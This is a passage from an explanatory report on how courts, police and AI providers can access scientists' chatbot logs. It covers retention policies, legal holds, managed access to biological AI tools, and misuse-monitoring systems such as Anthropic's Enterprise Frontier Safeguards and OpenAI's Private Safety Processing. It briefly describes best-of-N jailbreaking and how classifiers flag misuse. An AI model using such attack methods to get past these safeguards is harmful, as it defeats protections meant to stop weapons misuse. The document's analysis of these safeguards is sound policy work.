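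Collaboration agreements often restrict who may receive a partner's data, and AI agents make these restrictions easy to break by accident, as a recent trademark case shows. A court order required Alan Tillman, who was representing himself against Airbnb, to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting the company's confidential files to an AI tool. He told Airbnb's lawyers that "nothing has been uploaded," since he kept the files on his own drive, but he had given OpenAI's Codex access to the folder.

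On 2 December 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Kansas ruled that giving Codex access to files amounted to submitting them. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that the judge barred Tillman from using AI on the material and awarded Airbnb its reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion. Tillman had also conceded that he could not certify what happened in the provider's retention and backup systems, and few scientists could. The ruling interprets one order, but a laboratory that gives an agent access to a shared folder containing a partner's data could face the same argument.

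In *Morgan v. V2X* (2026), a court in Colorado allowed AI tools to be used with confidential material on conditions that included no training and no non-essential retention. Universities could put similar terms into collaboration agreements so that their scientists don't have to guess whether a partner objects.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied the newspaper's articles to train its models and that ChatGPT could repeat them. Users' chats could show how often ChatGPT did so. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

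According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered free and paid personal accounts, the Team plan for small businesses, and developers without a zero-data-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the plan for universities. The order, which came from a lawsuit unrelated to chemistry, could therefore have covered one of the chemist's two sessions but not the other.

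If she had deleted a chat from her personal ChatGPT account on 1 June 2025, OpenAI would ordinarily have erased its copy within 30 days. But its promise to do so had an exception for legal requirements, which included the court order. OpenAI would instead have had to store the chat separately under a legal hold, a duty to keep possible evidence. The company said that only a small legal and security team could access this storage, and only to meet legal obligations.

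The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the company's duty to keep new material as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It therefore had to keep a chat that the chemist deleted in Ohio on 1 June, but not one that a colleague deleted in Zurich the same day. If the chemist had deleted her chat on 1 October, the usual 30-day limit would have applied unless another legal duty required OpenAI to keep it.

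The main legal advantage of zero data retention is that a legal hold can't recover text the provider never stored. A hold also doesn't guarantee that a log will survive. The newspapers allege that OpenAI continued to delete chats after the order (The New York Times, *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI*, 2026). A company spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026).

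### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million. OpenAI began removing identifying details from the 20 million conversations but refused to hand over all of them. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over the full sample.

In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The newspapers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to find these with search terms. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, reasoning in part that users had voluntarily given their messages to OpenAI. OpenAI says it has complied. In March Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins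 Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The 20 million conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI presumably still had most of them because it routinely kept conversations, not because of the preservation order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excluded business, university and developer accounts.

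Any one conversation was unlikely to be chosen. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations (an invented figure) and the sample was random, each conversation had a one in 1,000 chance of being included. But a chemist with 500 stored conversations would have had about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of having at least one in the sample.

Redaction would have removed her name, but perhaps not the structure of her catalyst. Heavier redaction can make the sample less useful. OpenAI's first version contained more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation, and Wang called it "unusable". The company later supplied a version with fewer redactions.

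Handing logs to opposing lawyers does not count as publishing them for patent purposes. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop the newspapers from copying or printing irrelevant material. A recipe read aloud at a public trial would count as published. The greater danger to the chemist is that someone with access works with, or later joins, a competitor.

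Other providers have faced similar demands. In a case brought by music publishers, a court ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records. OpenAI says Anthropic had offered the sample voluntarily.

### Chats that a lawyer might have protected

In the US, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice from this kind of demand, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither applied to 31 documents recording an executive's exchanges with Claude about his defence against fraud charges (Rakoff, 2026).

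Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner had used it on his own initiative. He also found that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' data and disclose it to the authorities. Rakoff added that if Heppner's lawyer had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent.

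Judges in *Warner v. Gilbarco* in Michigan and *Morgan v. V2X* in Colorado reached the opposite result on work product. They protected AI-assisted material prepared by people representing themselves, because showing it to an AI tool was not the same as showing it to an opponent. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call Rakoff's ruling flawed in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that he did not decide whether a non-public tool or a different privacy policy would change the result. All three rulings came from trial courts, so other judges are free to disagree.

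The chemist could run into this problem if she asked a chatbot whether her catalyst infringed a rival's patent. The rival might obtain the exchange and use it to show that she knew about the patent, which can increase damages in the United States. If she pasted in her patent attorney's advice, she might also lose privilege over it, since Rakoff held that Heppner had given up privilege over any legal advice he shared with Claude. She would be safer using the university's account at the attorney's direction.

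Scientists who testify as expert witnesses may have to disclose their AI prompts. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a ruling that the prompts an expert's team used to choose documents for her to review formed part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts. A scientist who deletes her logs to protect her privacy could therefore weaken her own testimony.

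### Police and security agencies

FBI agents found Heppner's chats when they searched his home with a warrant. The government did not get them from Anthropic. A contract for zero data retention does not protect copies on a scientist's own laptop from such a search.

When US police go to a provider instead, the main law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. They generally need a warrant to obtain the contents of stored messages, but a subpoena is enough for basic account details such as a name and address. A provider may also volunteer information in an emergency that threatens someone's life. It is less clear how the Act applies to chatbots, because Congress wrote it with email and rented computers in mind. OpenAI cited the Act when asking a court to seal the chats of the person who killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. A US federal judge refused, according to Lee (2026)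 in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*.

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government has compelled American companies to give intelligence agencies the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. A virologist in Zurich who uses an American chatbot therefore has less protection from this power than one in Ohio. The government's orders are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they have covered chatbot logs.

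For a scientist who works on pathogens, a report from the provider to the authorities may be more likely than any of these demands. Anthropic reported the chikungunya platform on its own initiative. The policy covering Heppner's chats let Anthropic disclose data to regulators without a subpoena.

### Which losses are most likely

There are no figures on how often any of these losses occurs. The table gives rough judgements for the chemist, based on the law and the cases above.

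| Possible loss | Personal account | University account | Could she repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patent | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Yes, by filing within a year |
| European patent | Possible, but untested | Unlikely | No |
| Trade secret | A serious risk if anyone challenges it | Unlikely | Usually not |
| Breach of a duty to a journal, patient or partner | Immediate, unless she had permission | Immediate, unless she had permission | No, though she could report it |
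| Demand by a court or the police | Unlikely for any one chat | Less likely in a case like OpenAI's, which left out university accounts | Only if the provider had deleted the log before the duty to preserve it began |

Lawyers' warnings about AI tools often start with patents. DLA Piper's *Before you prompt* (2026), for example, points out that disclosing an invention early may rule out a patent almost everywhere. Golan and colleagues suggest filing a provisional application, an inexpensive first filing that sets a US date, before discussing the invention with a chatbot. This can remove most of the risk for the chemist. If the application describes the catalyst fully and she files in Europe within 12 months, she can normally claim the same date there. The provisional application would not protect her purification method, which she wants to keep secret, or excuse her for pasting in a competitor's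 manuscript.

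## What providers keep now and what is proposed for biology tools

A scientist who moves from a personal account to one her university pays for gets better protection against her queries being used to train models, but her query log may last just as long. On both personal and business plans, Anthropic keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, then erases its own copy within 30 days (Anthropic, *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*). Claude for Education, the university version, falls under the business terms, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

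Some laboratories reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send it requests. OpenAI's data guide for developers sets out its API terms. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* summarises his comparison of five consumer chatbots and covers personal accounts with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

| Account | How long the provider keeps text | Exceptions | Training by default | Date of terms |
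|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, personal | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Flagged text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | Yes, according to Christakis; Anthropic calls it a choice | Undated; training terms from August 2025 |
| Anthropic, business or university | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | As for personal accounts | No | Undated |
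| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | As for personal accounts | No | Undated |
| Anthropic, ZDR | Not stored, except for 30 days with the most capable models | Some customers are exempt from the 30 days | No | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, personal | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Longer under a legal duty | Yes | June 2025 for deletion; 2026 for training |
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm | No | Undated; later than 24 September 2026 |
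| OpenAI, ZDR | Not in monitoring logs | Some features still store data | No | As for the API |
| Google Gemini, personal | Depends on the user's settings | Chats seen by reviewers, up to 3 years | Yes | 2026 |

Christakis compared only consumer products, so his findings on Gemini don't apply to the versions Google sells to businesses and universities. On a personal Gemini account, turning off the "Keep Activity" setting generally stops Google from saving chats, but then the user can't return to an unfinished draft the next day. Christakis thinks this pushes people to leave the setting on even if they would rather not contribute their chats.

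### Flags that outlast the text

If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven. These longer periods matter most to scientists who work on dangerous subjects, and a university account does not shorten them.

Suppose the virologist asks her influenza question on 1 December 2026, the system wrongly flags it, and she deletes the chat that evening. Without the flag, Anthropic would erase the text by the end of the month. With the flag, it could keep the text until December 2028 and the score until December 2033. For the last five years, it could have the score without the text that would show the flag was a mistake. Neither of Anthropic's pages says whether the company deletes the score if a reviewer decides she did nothing wrong.

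When Anthropic introduced the choice in 2025 to let it train on users' chats, it argued that the data would make its detection systems more accurate and "less likely to flag harmless conversations". That could help virologists as a group, since their ordinary questions are the ones a poorly trained classifier gets wrong. But one virologist's chats would hardly change the error rate, and she alone would bear the risk to her unpublished work. If she later turns the setting off, Anthropic stops using her old and new chats for future training, but it does not remove them from models it has already trained or from training runs in progress.

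### Who reads the chats

Cox reported in September 2026 that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT prompts, and that they can see whole conversations. The contractors rate and criticise the answers, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it from presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

A scientist has more to lose when someone reads her whole conversation than when they read isolated prompts. Even without her name, a long exchange about a manuscript may contain the hypothesis, the data and the weaknesses a referee would look for. A chat on a personal account may also be more likely to be read by a contractor judging its style than by a safety reviewer, although neither company publishes figures.

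Christakis asked the five chatbots he compared how likely unpublished academic ideas from a chat were to leak to other users. Each answer described the risk as very low or extremely low, then recommended precautions such as calling a new idea "Concept X" or moving sensitive work to a local model. DeepSeek's answer advised against sharing anything the user would not want to see in a competitor's grant proposal. These answers are poor evidence of how the companies handle data, because a chatbot has no access to its provider's training records. They do show that a user who asked would get a much more cautious message than the product's design suggests.

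He recommends that providers tell users, where feasible, when a conversation goes to a human reviewer. This would ease one cause of chilling effects, because scientists who had never been reviewed would no longer have to wonder whether they had been. But a notice might frighten users who receive one, and a provider investigating a real weapons attempt would not want to warn the suspect. A provider could delay the notice until the review was over and send it only to users it had cleared.

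### Zero retention with exceptions

OpenAI offers its API customers two ways to keep prompts and answers out of its monitoring logs, and both need its approval. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI's products can still store conversations in order to work normally. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also restricts that storage.

OpenAI's guide lists stored conversations, uploaded files, agents and fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own data) as ineligible for ZDR. If a biologist fine-tuned a model on her unpublished protein measurements, they could therefore stay on OpenAI's servers until she deleted them, even though her laboratory had ZDR. If she connected the model to another company's database, that company's retention rules would apply to whatever she sent there.

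OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models after written notice. It may then keep the customer's text in encrypted logs that no human reviews unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep only the text its classifiers flag and let people read that text. A university that has promised a partner that nothing will be stored should allow for such a notice in its agreement.

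In return for either arrangement, the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. A university with ZDR would therefore do some of the monitoring itself. This could help the virologist, because her university knows about her biosafety approval. It could also worry her more, because her employer has more power over her career than OpenAI does.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

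On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without offering zero data retention (ZDR) for either. A new rule requires Anthropic to keep every prompt and answer for 30 days on every platform where it offers the models. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and only approved partners can use Mythos 5.

The rule affected only organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. Anthropic already stored text from personal accounts, so the rule changed nothing for most researchers, who use free or self-paid accounts.

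Anthropic hoped to use stored text to detect attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt so that one might get through. Its other examples were state espionage and extortion with stolen data. None of the examples came from biology, and the cases Anthropic published in September suggest that signs of misuse there are more likely to be found in who is asking than in repeated attempts.

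Anthropic later added the theft of customers' login credentials, which it says is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. This monitoring protects customers directly. If someone stole a laboratory's API key and used it to ask about toxins, the laboratory would want to know before anyone suspected its staff.

Under the first version of the rule, Anthropic's employees could open a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use software that stopped them from copying or downloading the text, and a tamper-proof log would record each time they opened a conversation.

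Anthropic changed this wording within months. The revised version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, drops the word "serious" and lists a flag as an example of a reason for review, rather than as one of only two reasons. Anthropic still promises a small group of reviewers and a tamper-proof log, but the revised version no longer mentions a block on copying. Anthropic would at first keep text beyond 30 days only for a safety investigation or a legal duty, but now a flag from an automated system is enough.

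The company may have been describing the same practice more accurately. But the difference could be large for a scientist who attracts false flags, because an investigation presumably starts with a person's decision, whereas a classifier can raise a flag without anyone's involvement. Anthropic makes organisations that had ZDR these promises about access, and its current *Data retention practices for Covered Models* does not extend them to personal accounts.

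Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists every model under the rule. The company added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It also reduced the number of customers who had to accept the rule, announcing on 1 September that eligible organisations could use Fable with ZDR until a system of customer-held logs was ready. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that the system had entered public beta.

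The exemption covers internal business applications at organisations whose privacy or regulatory duties make storage by Anthropic difficult. Anthropic calls it temporary and may withdraw it, including in response to misuse. Anthropic's classifiers still check each request as it arrives. The exemption lists the three Fable models but not Mythos.

Anthropic says it designed the new system with more than 100 customers. The industries it lists include finance, healthcare, law and the public sector, but not universities. A university hospital with legal duties to its patients would have a good case for an exemption, and a stronger one than a chemistry department that only fears being overtaken by a rival, even if the department has more to lose.

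An organisation can instead split its work, because the rule applies to each workspace in an account separately. A laboratory could send unpublished structures to an older Claude model in a workspace with ZDR, and use Fable in another workspace for questions that reveal nothing confidential. Its most original research would then be done with the weaker model.

### The plans offered to scientists

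In August 2026 Anthropic opened 10,000 seats to scientists for a year, either free or, with higher usage limits, for $15 a month. According to the University of Rhode Island, the head of a research group applies for the laboratory and can add up to 25 members. Anthropic's commercial terms apply to the offer, according to its *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026). The university told its researchers that Anthropic had promised not to train on their data.

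OpenAI has a similar programme for academic researchers, which it plans to expand to 100,000 people through 2027. Each participant can invite up to four collaborators. OpenAI promises "business-grade" privacy and does not train on the data by default. Researchers whose university already has ChatGPT Edu get their free access through the university's workspace.

These plans probably improve confidentiality for most scientists who join, because few have a main AI tool that their institution pays for. The chemist with the new catalyst would be in a much stronger legal position on either plan than on a consumer account. But neither plan includes a promise that the provider will store nothing. Anthropic's longer retention periods for flagged material also apply to its commercial products, and OpenAI stored and classified enrolled scientists' messages for its study of how they use ChatGPT.

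Anthropic's plan also links the log more closely to a person, because the company checks that the head of the group is eligible. This could help the virologist if a reviewer sees that she runs an influenza laboratory, but anyone who obtained the log would also know whose it was.

After 12 months, Anthropic renews the seats at the plan's price at that time. A group that can't afford this may return to personal accounts, where Anthropic can train on its chats if the setting allows it. A laboratory that joins should decide in advance what it will do with its conversations when the year ends.

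### Access to less restricted models

Vetting could give biologists access to answers that a provider refuses to ordinary users. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but lacks some of its biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to approved partners. OpenAI has outlined trusted access for qualified institutions, combined with monitoring.

Anthropic's list of covered models gives the date on which each came under the rule but not the conditions for becoming a partner. A virologist can't tell from it whether a biosafety certificate would be enough, or whether an independent scientist could ever qualify. The terms on logging are clearer. Anthropic keeps partners' exchanges with Mythos for at least 30 days, and the temporary exemption does not cover them. So the users Anthropic has vetted most carefully have less chance of avoiding logging than a bank that uses Fable.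 This makes sense if the danger comes from what the model will answer, but it means that vetting adds to logging instead of replacing it.

### A framework for biological AI tools

Scientists can download many biological AI tools and run them where no provider keeps a log. A developer that releases a tool this way can never take it back.

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose that developers decide how to release a tool based on its risk. Managed access means giving a tool only to vetted users. The paper, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, draws on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. It sorts tools into four levels of risk and sets different conditions for downloading the whole model and for using it through an API, where it stays on the host's computers.

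| Risk | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, not tested in the laboratory | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
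| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experimental data | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

The checks would become stricter as the risk increases. To identify a user, the host would confirm an email address or phone number and look for a link to a relevant institution or group. If access requires a reason, the user might also have to show government identification or join a video call. The host would look for publications, conference talks or an ORCID, the identification number that many researchers use. For a specific project, it would check grant documents and the institution's support, or call a colleague who knew the plans.

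Above the lowest level, a user who reaches the model through an API faces checks one level lighter than a user who downloads it. A scientist can therefore give up some privacy about her queries in return for fewer questions about herself. The virologist might prefer to use a level 3 tool through an API because an institutional email would be enough. A company designing a patentable protein might prefer to explain itself once, download the tool, and keep its sequences private.

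This choice is harder at level 4, because downloading the tool would keep the virologist's queries private, but she would have to show the host her grant and project plan, which may reveal more than any single query. The host's staff would need a duty of confidentiality like a referee's.

Carter and Butchello describe how a host could count each API user's queries, look for unusual patterns, and verify high-volume users more carefully. Software could also check what users submit and flag, for example, a request to a general-purpose tool for designs related to a dangerous pathogen. The host would log any flags, then contact the user or have the tool refuse. Some participants suggested a link to law enforcement where warranted.

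A host could count queries without seeing their text or any unpublished work in it. To check inputs, the host must process the sequence but need not keep it. The framework leaves these choices to the host and specifies no retention period. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many of the monitoring methods are underdeveloped and need investment to catch real risks without hindering useful research.

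### What researchers told the Nuclear Threat Initiative

The people interviewed for the framework raised objections relevant to chilling effects. One said that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests will make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. This is one person's view of what others may do, but it fits the behaviour of the grant holders who reworded their proposals after lobbyists listed their projects.

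That objection affects who should run the tools. Carter and Butchello suggest that a funder could host them for its own grant holders, since it already knows who they are and what they are working on, which would make vetting easy and accurate. But the funder would then hold the scientist's queries while also deciding on her next grant, and it may be the organisation she most fears seeing them. A funder that hosted a tool could reassure its grant holders by having another body hold the logs and by barring anyone who assesses applications from seeing them.

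Interviewees also doubted that scientists abroad would trust a platform run by the US government. Several worried about people at new or poorly funded institutions, particularly in the Global South, because the usual signs of legitimacy favour established universities. One wanted a person, not software, to judge users' evidence. A person can consider unusual circumstances, but can also be prejudiced about where good science comes from.

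Developers also had practical difficulties. Small organisations cited the cost of hosting and of lawyers to write licences. When a grant ends, academic groups may lose the staff who run the checks. Many journals and funders require authors to make their tools openly available, so developers who restrict access may have fewer places to publish. Several interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what to release.

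Scientists already accept light checks. GISAID, a database that many virologists use for influenza genomes, requires an institutional email address and agreement to its terms. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 on its servers but gives the downloadable model only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. These are good precedents for registration, but weaker evidence of how scientists would react if a host examined their queries for signs of weapons work.

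### Know Your Scientist

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a stricter system, in which the host would monitor users' conduct over time. The system borrows from the rules that require banks to identify their customers and look for signs of money laundering. The paper argues that software can't reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so the host should decide whether to trust the person designing it. Each of the system's three tiers would create its own records.

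| Tier | How it works | What would go on record |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional vouching | A university confirms the scientist's identity, role and purpose, and checks that she is not on a government exclusion list | Her application, her declared purpose and the university's approval |
| Output screening | Software compares the sequences the tool generates with known pathogens and harmful functions | Flagged sequences, which the host may hold back for review, and the related activity |
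| Behaviour monitoring | Software looks for activity that does not fit her declared purpose | Earlier flags, accumulated risk scores and patterns of use |

The declared purpose is the most useful part for a legitimate scientist. If someone developing influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins, the software will flag them, but a reviewer can see that they fit her project. The reviewer would look more closely at the same sequences from someone who said he was studying mitochondria. The virologist's many earlier questions about influenza, which could count against her under ordinary monitoring, would support her stated purpose.

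Checking scientists' queries against their declared purpose could also penalise curiosity. A mitochondria researcher who suspects that a viral protein uses the pathway he studies has a good reason to generate one, but his declared purpose doesn't cover it. He would have to update his application, risk a review or drop the idea. Broad statements of purpose would reduce this problem but make the monitoring less informative. It would be better to let scientists add a one-line explanation when they stray from their stated subject.

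Feldman and colleagues require a human decision before anyone loses access. But they want hosts to share a register of excluded people and institutions, so that someone banned from one tool can't move to another. They leave appeals to each host. A scientist excluded by mistake could therefore lose access to all the hosted tools in her field.

In the virologist's earlier calculation, asking had an expected cost of $53.80 and a benefit of $100. If a suspension shut her out of every tool and cost her $60,000 instead of $2,000, the expected cost would rise to $106 and she would not ask, even though the chance of a false flag had not changed. A shared register would need a fast, independent appeal and should list only cases that a second reviewer has confirmed.

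Institutions would also have reason to be cautious about whom they vouch for, because a university that repeatedly vouched for people who broke the rules could lose access for everyone there. It might refuse to sponsor visitors, students or anyone whose work was hard to explain, as some institutions did in response to the select-agent rules.

Feldman and colleagues expect the checks to cause little inconvenience, since scientists already seek approval for laboratory work and grants. They add that banks identify every customer and still process huge numbers of payments. The bank comparison is not very reassuring, because people can hardly manage without an account, whereas a biologist can download an open model or choose another research problem. The proposal is not backed by a trial showing how many legitimate users would accept the checks.

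The monitoring also works only for hosted tools, a limit stated in the paper, so developers would have to stop releasing them openly. According to the paper, a hostile state could still set up a front institution, and a trusted insider might misuse a tool slowly enough to escape notice. The system should work best against people acting alone, who would struggle to find an institution to vouch for them.

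Feldman and colleagues call for activity logging but do not specify whether the host would keep sequences that raised no flag, which is the most important detail for confidentiality. The third tier might need only dates, scores and broad categories. If the host kept every sequence, it would build a detailed record of unpublished designs from many competing laboratories.

### DNA orders as a precedent

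Companies that make DNA to order already vet their customers, and both proposals draw on this practice. According to Carter and Butchello, good practice for a harmless sequence is to check that the customer has an institutional affiliation. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the company makes further checks, which often include proof that the institution is legitimate and signed approval from its biosafety officer. These further checks go beyond what the framework calls for even at its highest risk level. Under US guidance from 2024, companies should compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and verify who is buying.

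Such a company has to hold sensitive information. To fill an order, it needs the exact sequence, who is paying and where to send the DNA, and the biosafety officer's signature adds a description of the work. Scientists routinely entrust unpublished designs to these companies. An AI host could learn from how these companies grade their checks, requiring little explanation for most orders and a lot for a few.

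But a DNA order is a much narrower record than a query log. A scientist places it after she has settled on a sequence, so it leaves out the designs she rejected, the questions she was embarrassed to ask and the ideas she had not yet worked out. A dangerous order also puts physical material in someone's hands, which justifies more intrusive checks than a dangerous question does. The precedent therefore supports checking who uses high-risk tools much more than it supports keeping records of months of exploratory work.

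Feldman and colleagues reply that checking DNA orders alone leaves gaps, because someone could pass a design to others or buy the DNA abroad. AI has also made screening harder. Microsoft researchers and their colleagues tested whether biological AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences from companies' screening. They judged some of their data and tools too risky to publish openly, so they shared them through tiered access.

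That work is a good reason to monitor tools that could produce such disguises, but a weaker reason to monitor other tools. A tool that predicts whether two proteins bind, for example, does not help anyone hide an order. A design also has to be made into DNA before it can infect anyone, so better screening of orders reduces the need to record how scientists arrived at their designs.

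## Monitoring designs that limit who sees the queries

A company that makes DNA has to know the exact sequence it is making. An AI provider's software also has to process a prompt to answer it, but the provider's staff don't have to read it, and the copy used for monitoring can be stored on someone else's servers. Several designs that make use of this differ in who holds the text, who holds the decryption keys, who is told about a flag, and how much information is shared with it.

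### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026 as an alternative to its 30-day rule. It opened a public beta on 23 November, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. If the virologist's university joined, her influenza question would go through these steps:

1. Classifiers check the question and the answer as they pass through, as they do for any customer with zero data retention (ZDR).
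2. The system writes the exchange to cloud storage that the university controls, under the university's own encryption key.
3. Automated software reads a "rolling window" of recent exchanges across sessions and accounts. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen login details.
4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which the university's security team collects from its own storage or through an API.
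5. The team reads the flagged transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the Safety Case itself contains no prompts or answers. Once an exchange has reached the customer's storage, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy or uses it to train models or classifiers, and their staff can't review it. This protects the virologist's unpublished work, but wrongly flagging her can't help improve the classifier unless her university reports the mistake in enough detail.

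Anthropic has published less about how well the monitoring works. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the company does not disclose the window's length. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, written before the beta, expected customers to keep the data for 30 days. If the window is also 30 days, it will never contain two revealing questions from someone who asks one every five weeks. The announcement also gives no detection or false-positive rate.

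In September Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options, so a university that turns on customer-owned storage may not get fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing the data and for each time the monitoring software reads it.

Many laboratories won't be able to choose EFS. It is for eligible organisations, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that applying does not guarantee access. Help Net Security notes that the customers who helped design it were a self-selected group of large buyers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

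Who can see the queries also depends on how a university accesses Claude. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays within its environment. Support for Microsoft's equivalent, Foundry, is still to come. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* promises eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, though it plans to let them use their own storage and keys. For customers outside the programme, AWS staff may already read whatever a classifier flags. AWS wrote these terms before the beta opened and may revise them, so a university that relies on them should ask AWS before January whether they still apply.

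### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed the company's own system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. PSP also checks each request as it arrives and then looks for patterns across related requests. The customer's text can stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

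PSP differs from EFS mainly in what happens after a flag. Under PSP, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said the design was entirely feasible but hard for outsiders to verify.

This arrangement works well for the virologist until the system wrongly flags one of her conversations. OpenAI might see only "biology, high severity" and suspend her laboratory's access without being able to read the question that would have cleared her. The laboratory could appeal by sharing the relevant text, but it would lose some confidentiality. If the conversation included a partner's data, the laboratory might not be free to share it at all.

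PSP has moved beyond the preview. OpenAI's developer documentation lists it as an option for customers with ZDR and refers them to a set-up guide and a technical white paper, which the company had promised for September. Customers must provide their own storage and meet further technical requirements. The version in which OpenAI stores the text is called Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off".

The documentation makes a weaker promise about that second version than the preview does, because it allows human review where the law requires it. If only the customer could decrypt the text, OpenAI could not review it even under a court order, so the exception suggests that the company may have some way to read it. The version with storage on the university's side is the better choice for a scientist whose main worry is litigation.

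Both versions have exceptions. Even under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review. A paediatric researcher who uploads clinical photographs could trigger this by accident. OpenAI may also hold an encrypted, partly processed form of a prompt on its processors for up to 24 hours to handle repeated text faster.

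Both companies' systems leave out the accounts that most researchers use. PSP is for eligible business and API customers, and OpenAI's ZDR controls do not apply to its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

### What moving the log changes in court

Keeping the log at the university changes who receives a demand for it. A rival who sued the chemist's university over her catalyst could ask the university for the exchanges directly. At a public university in the United States, the exchanges might also fall under state open-records laws, although many of those laws exempt unpublished research.

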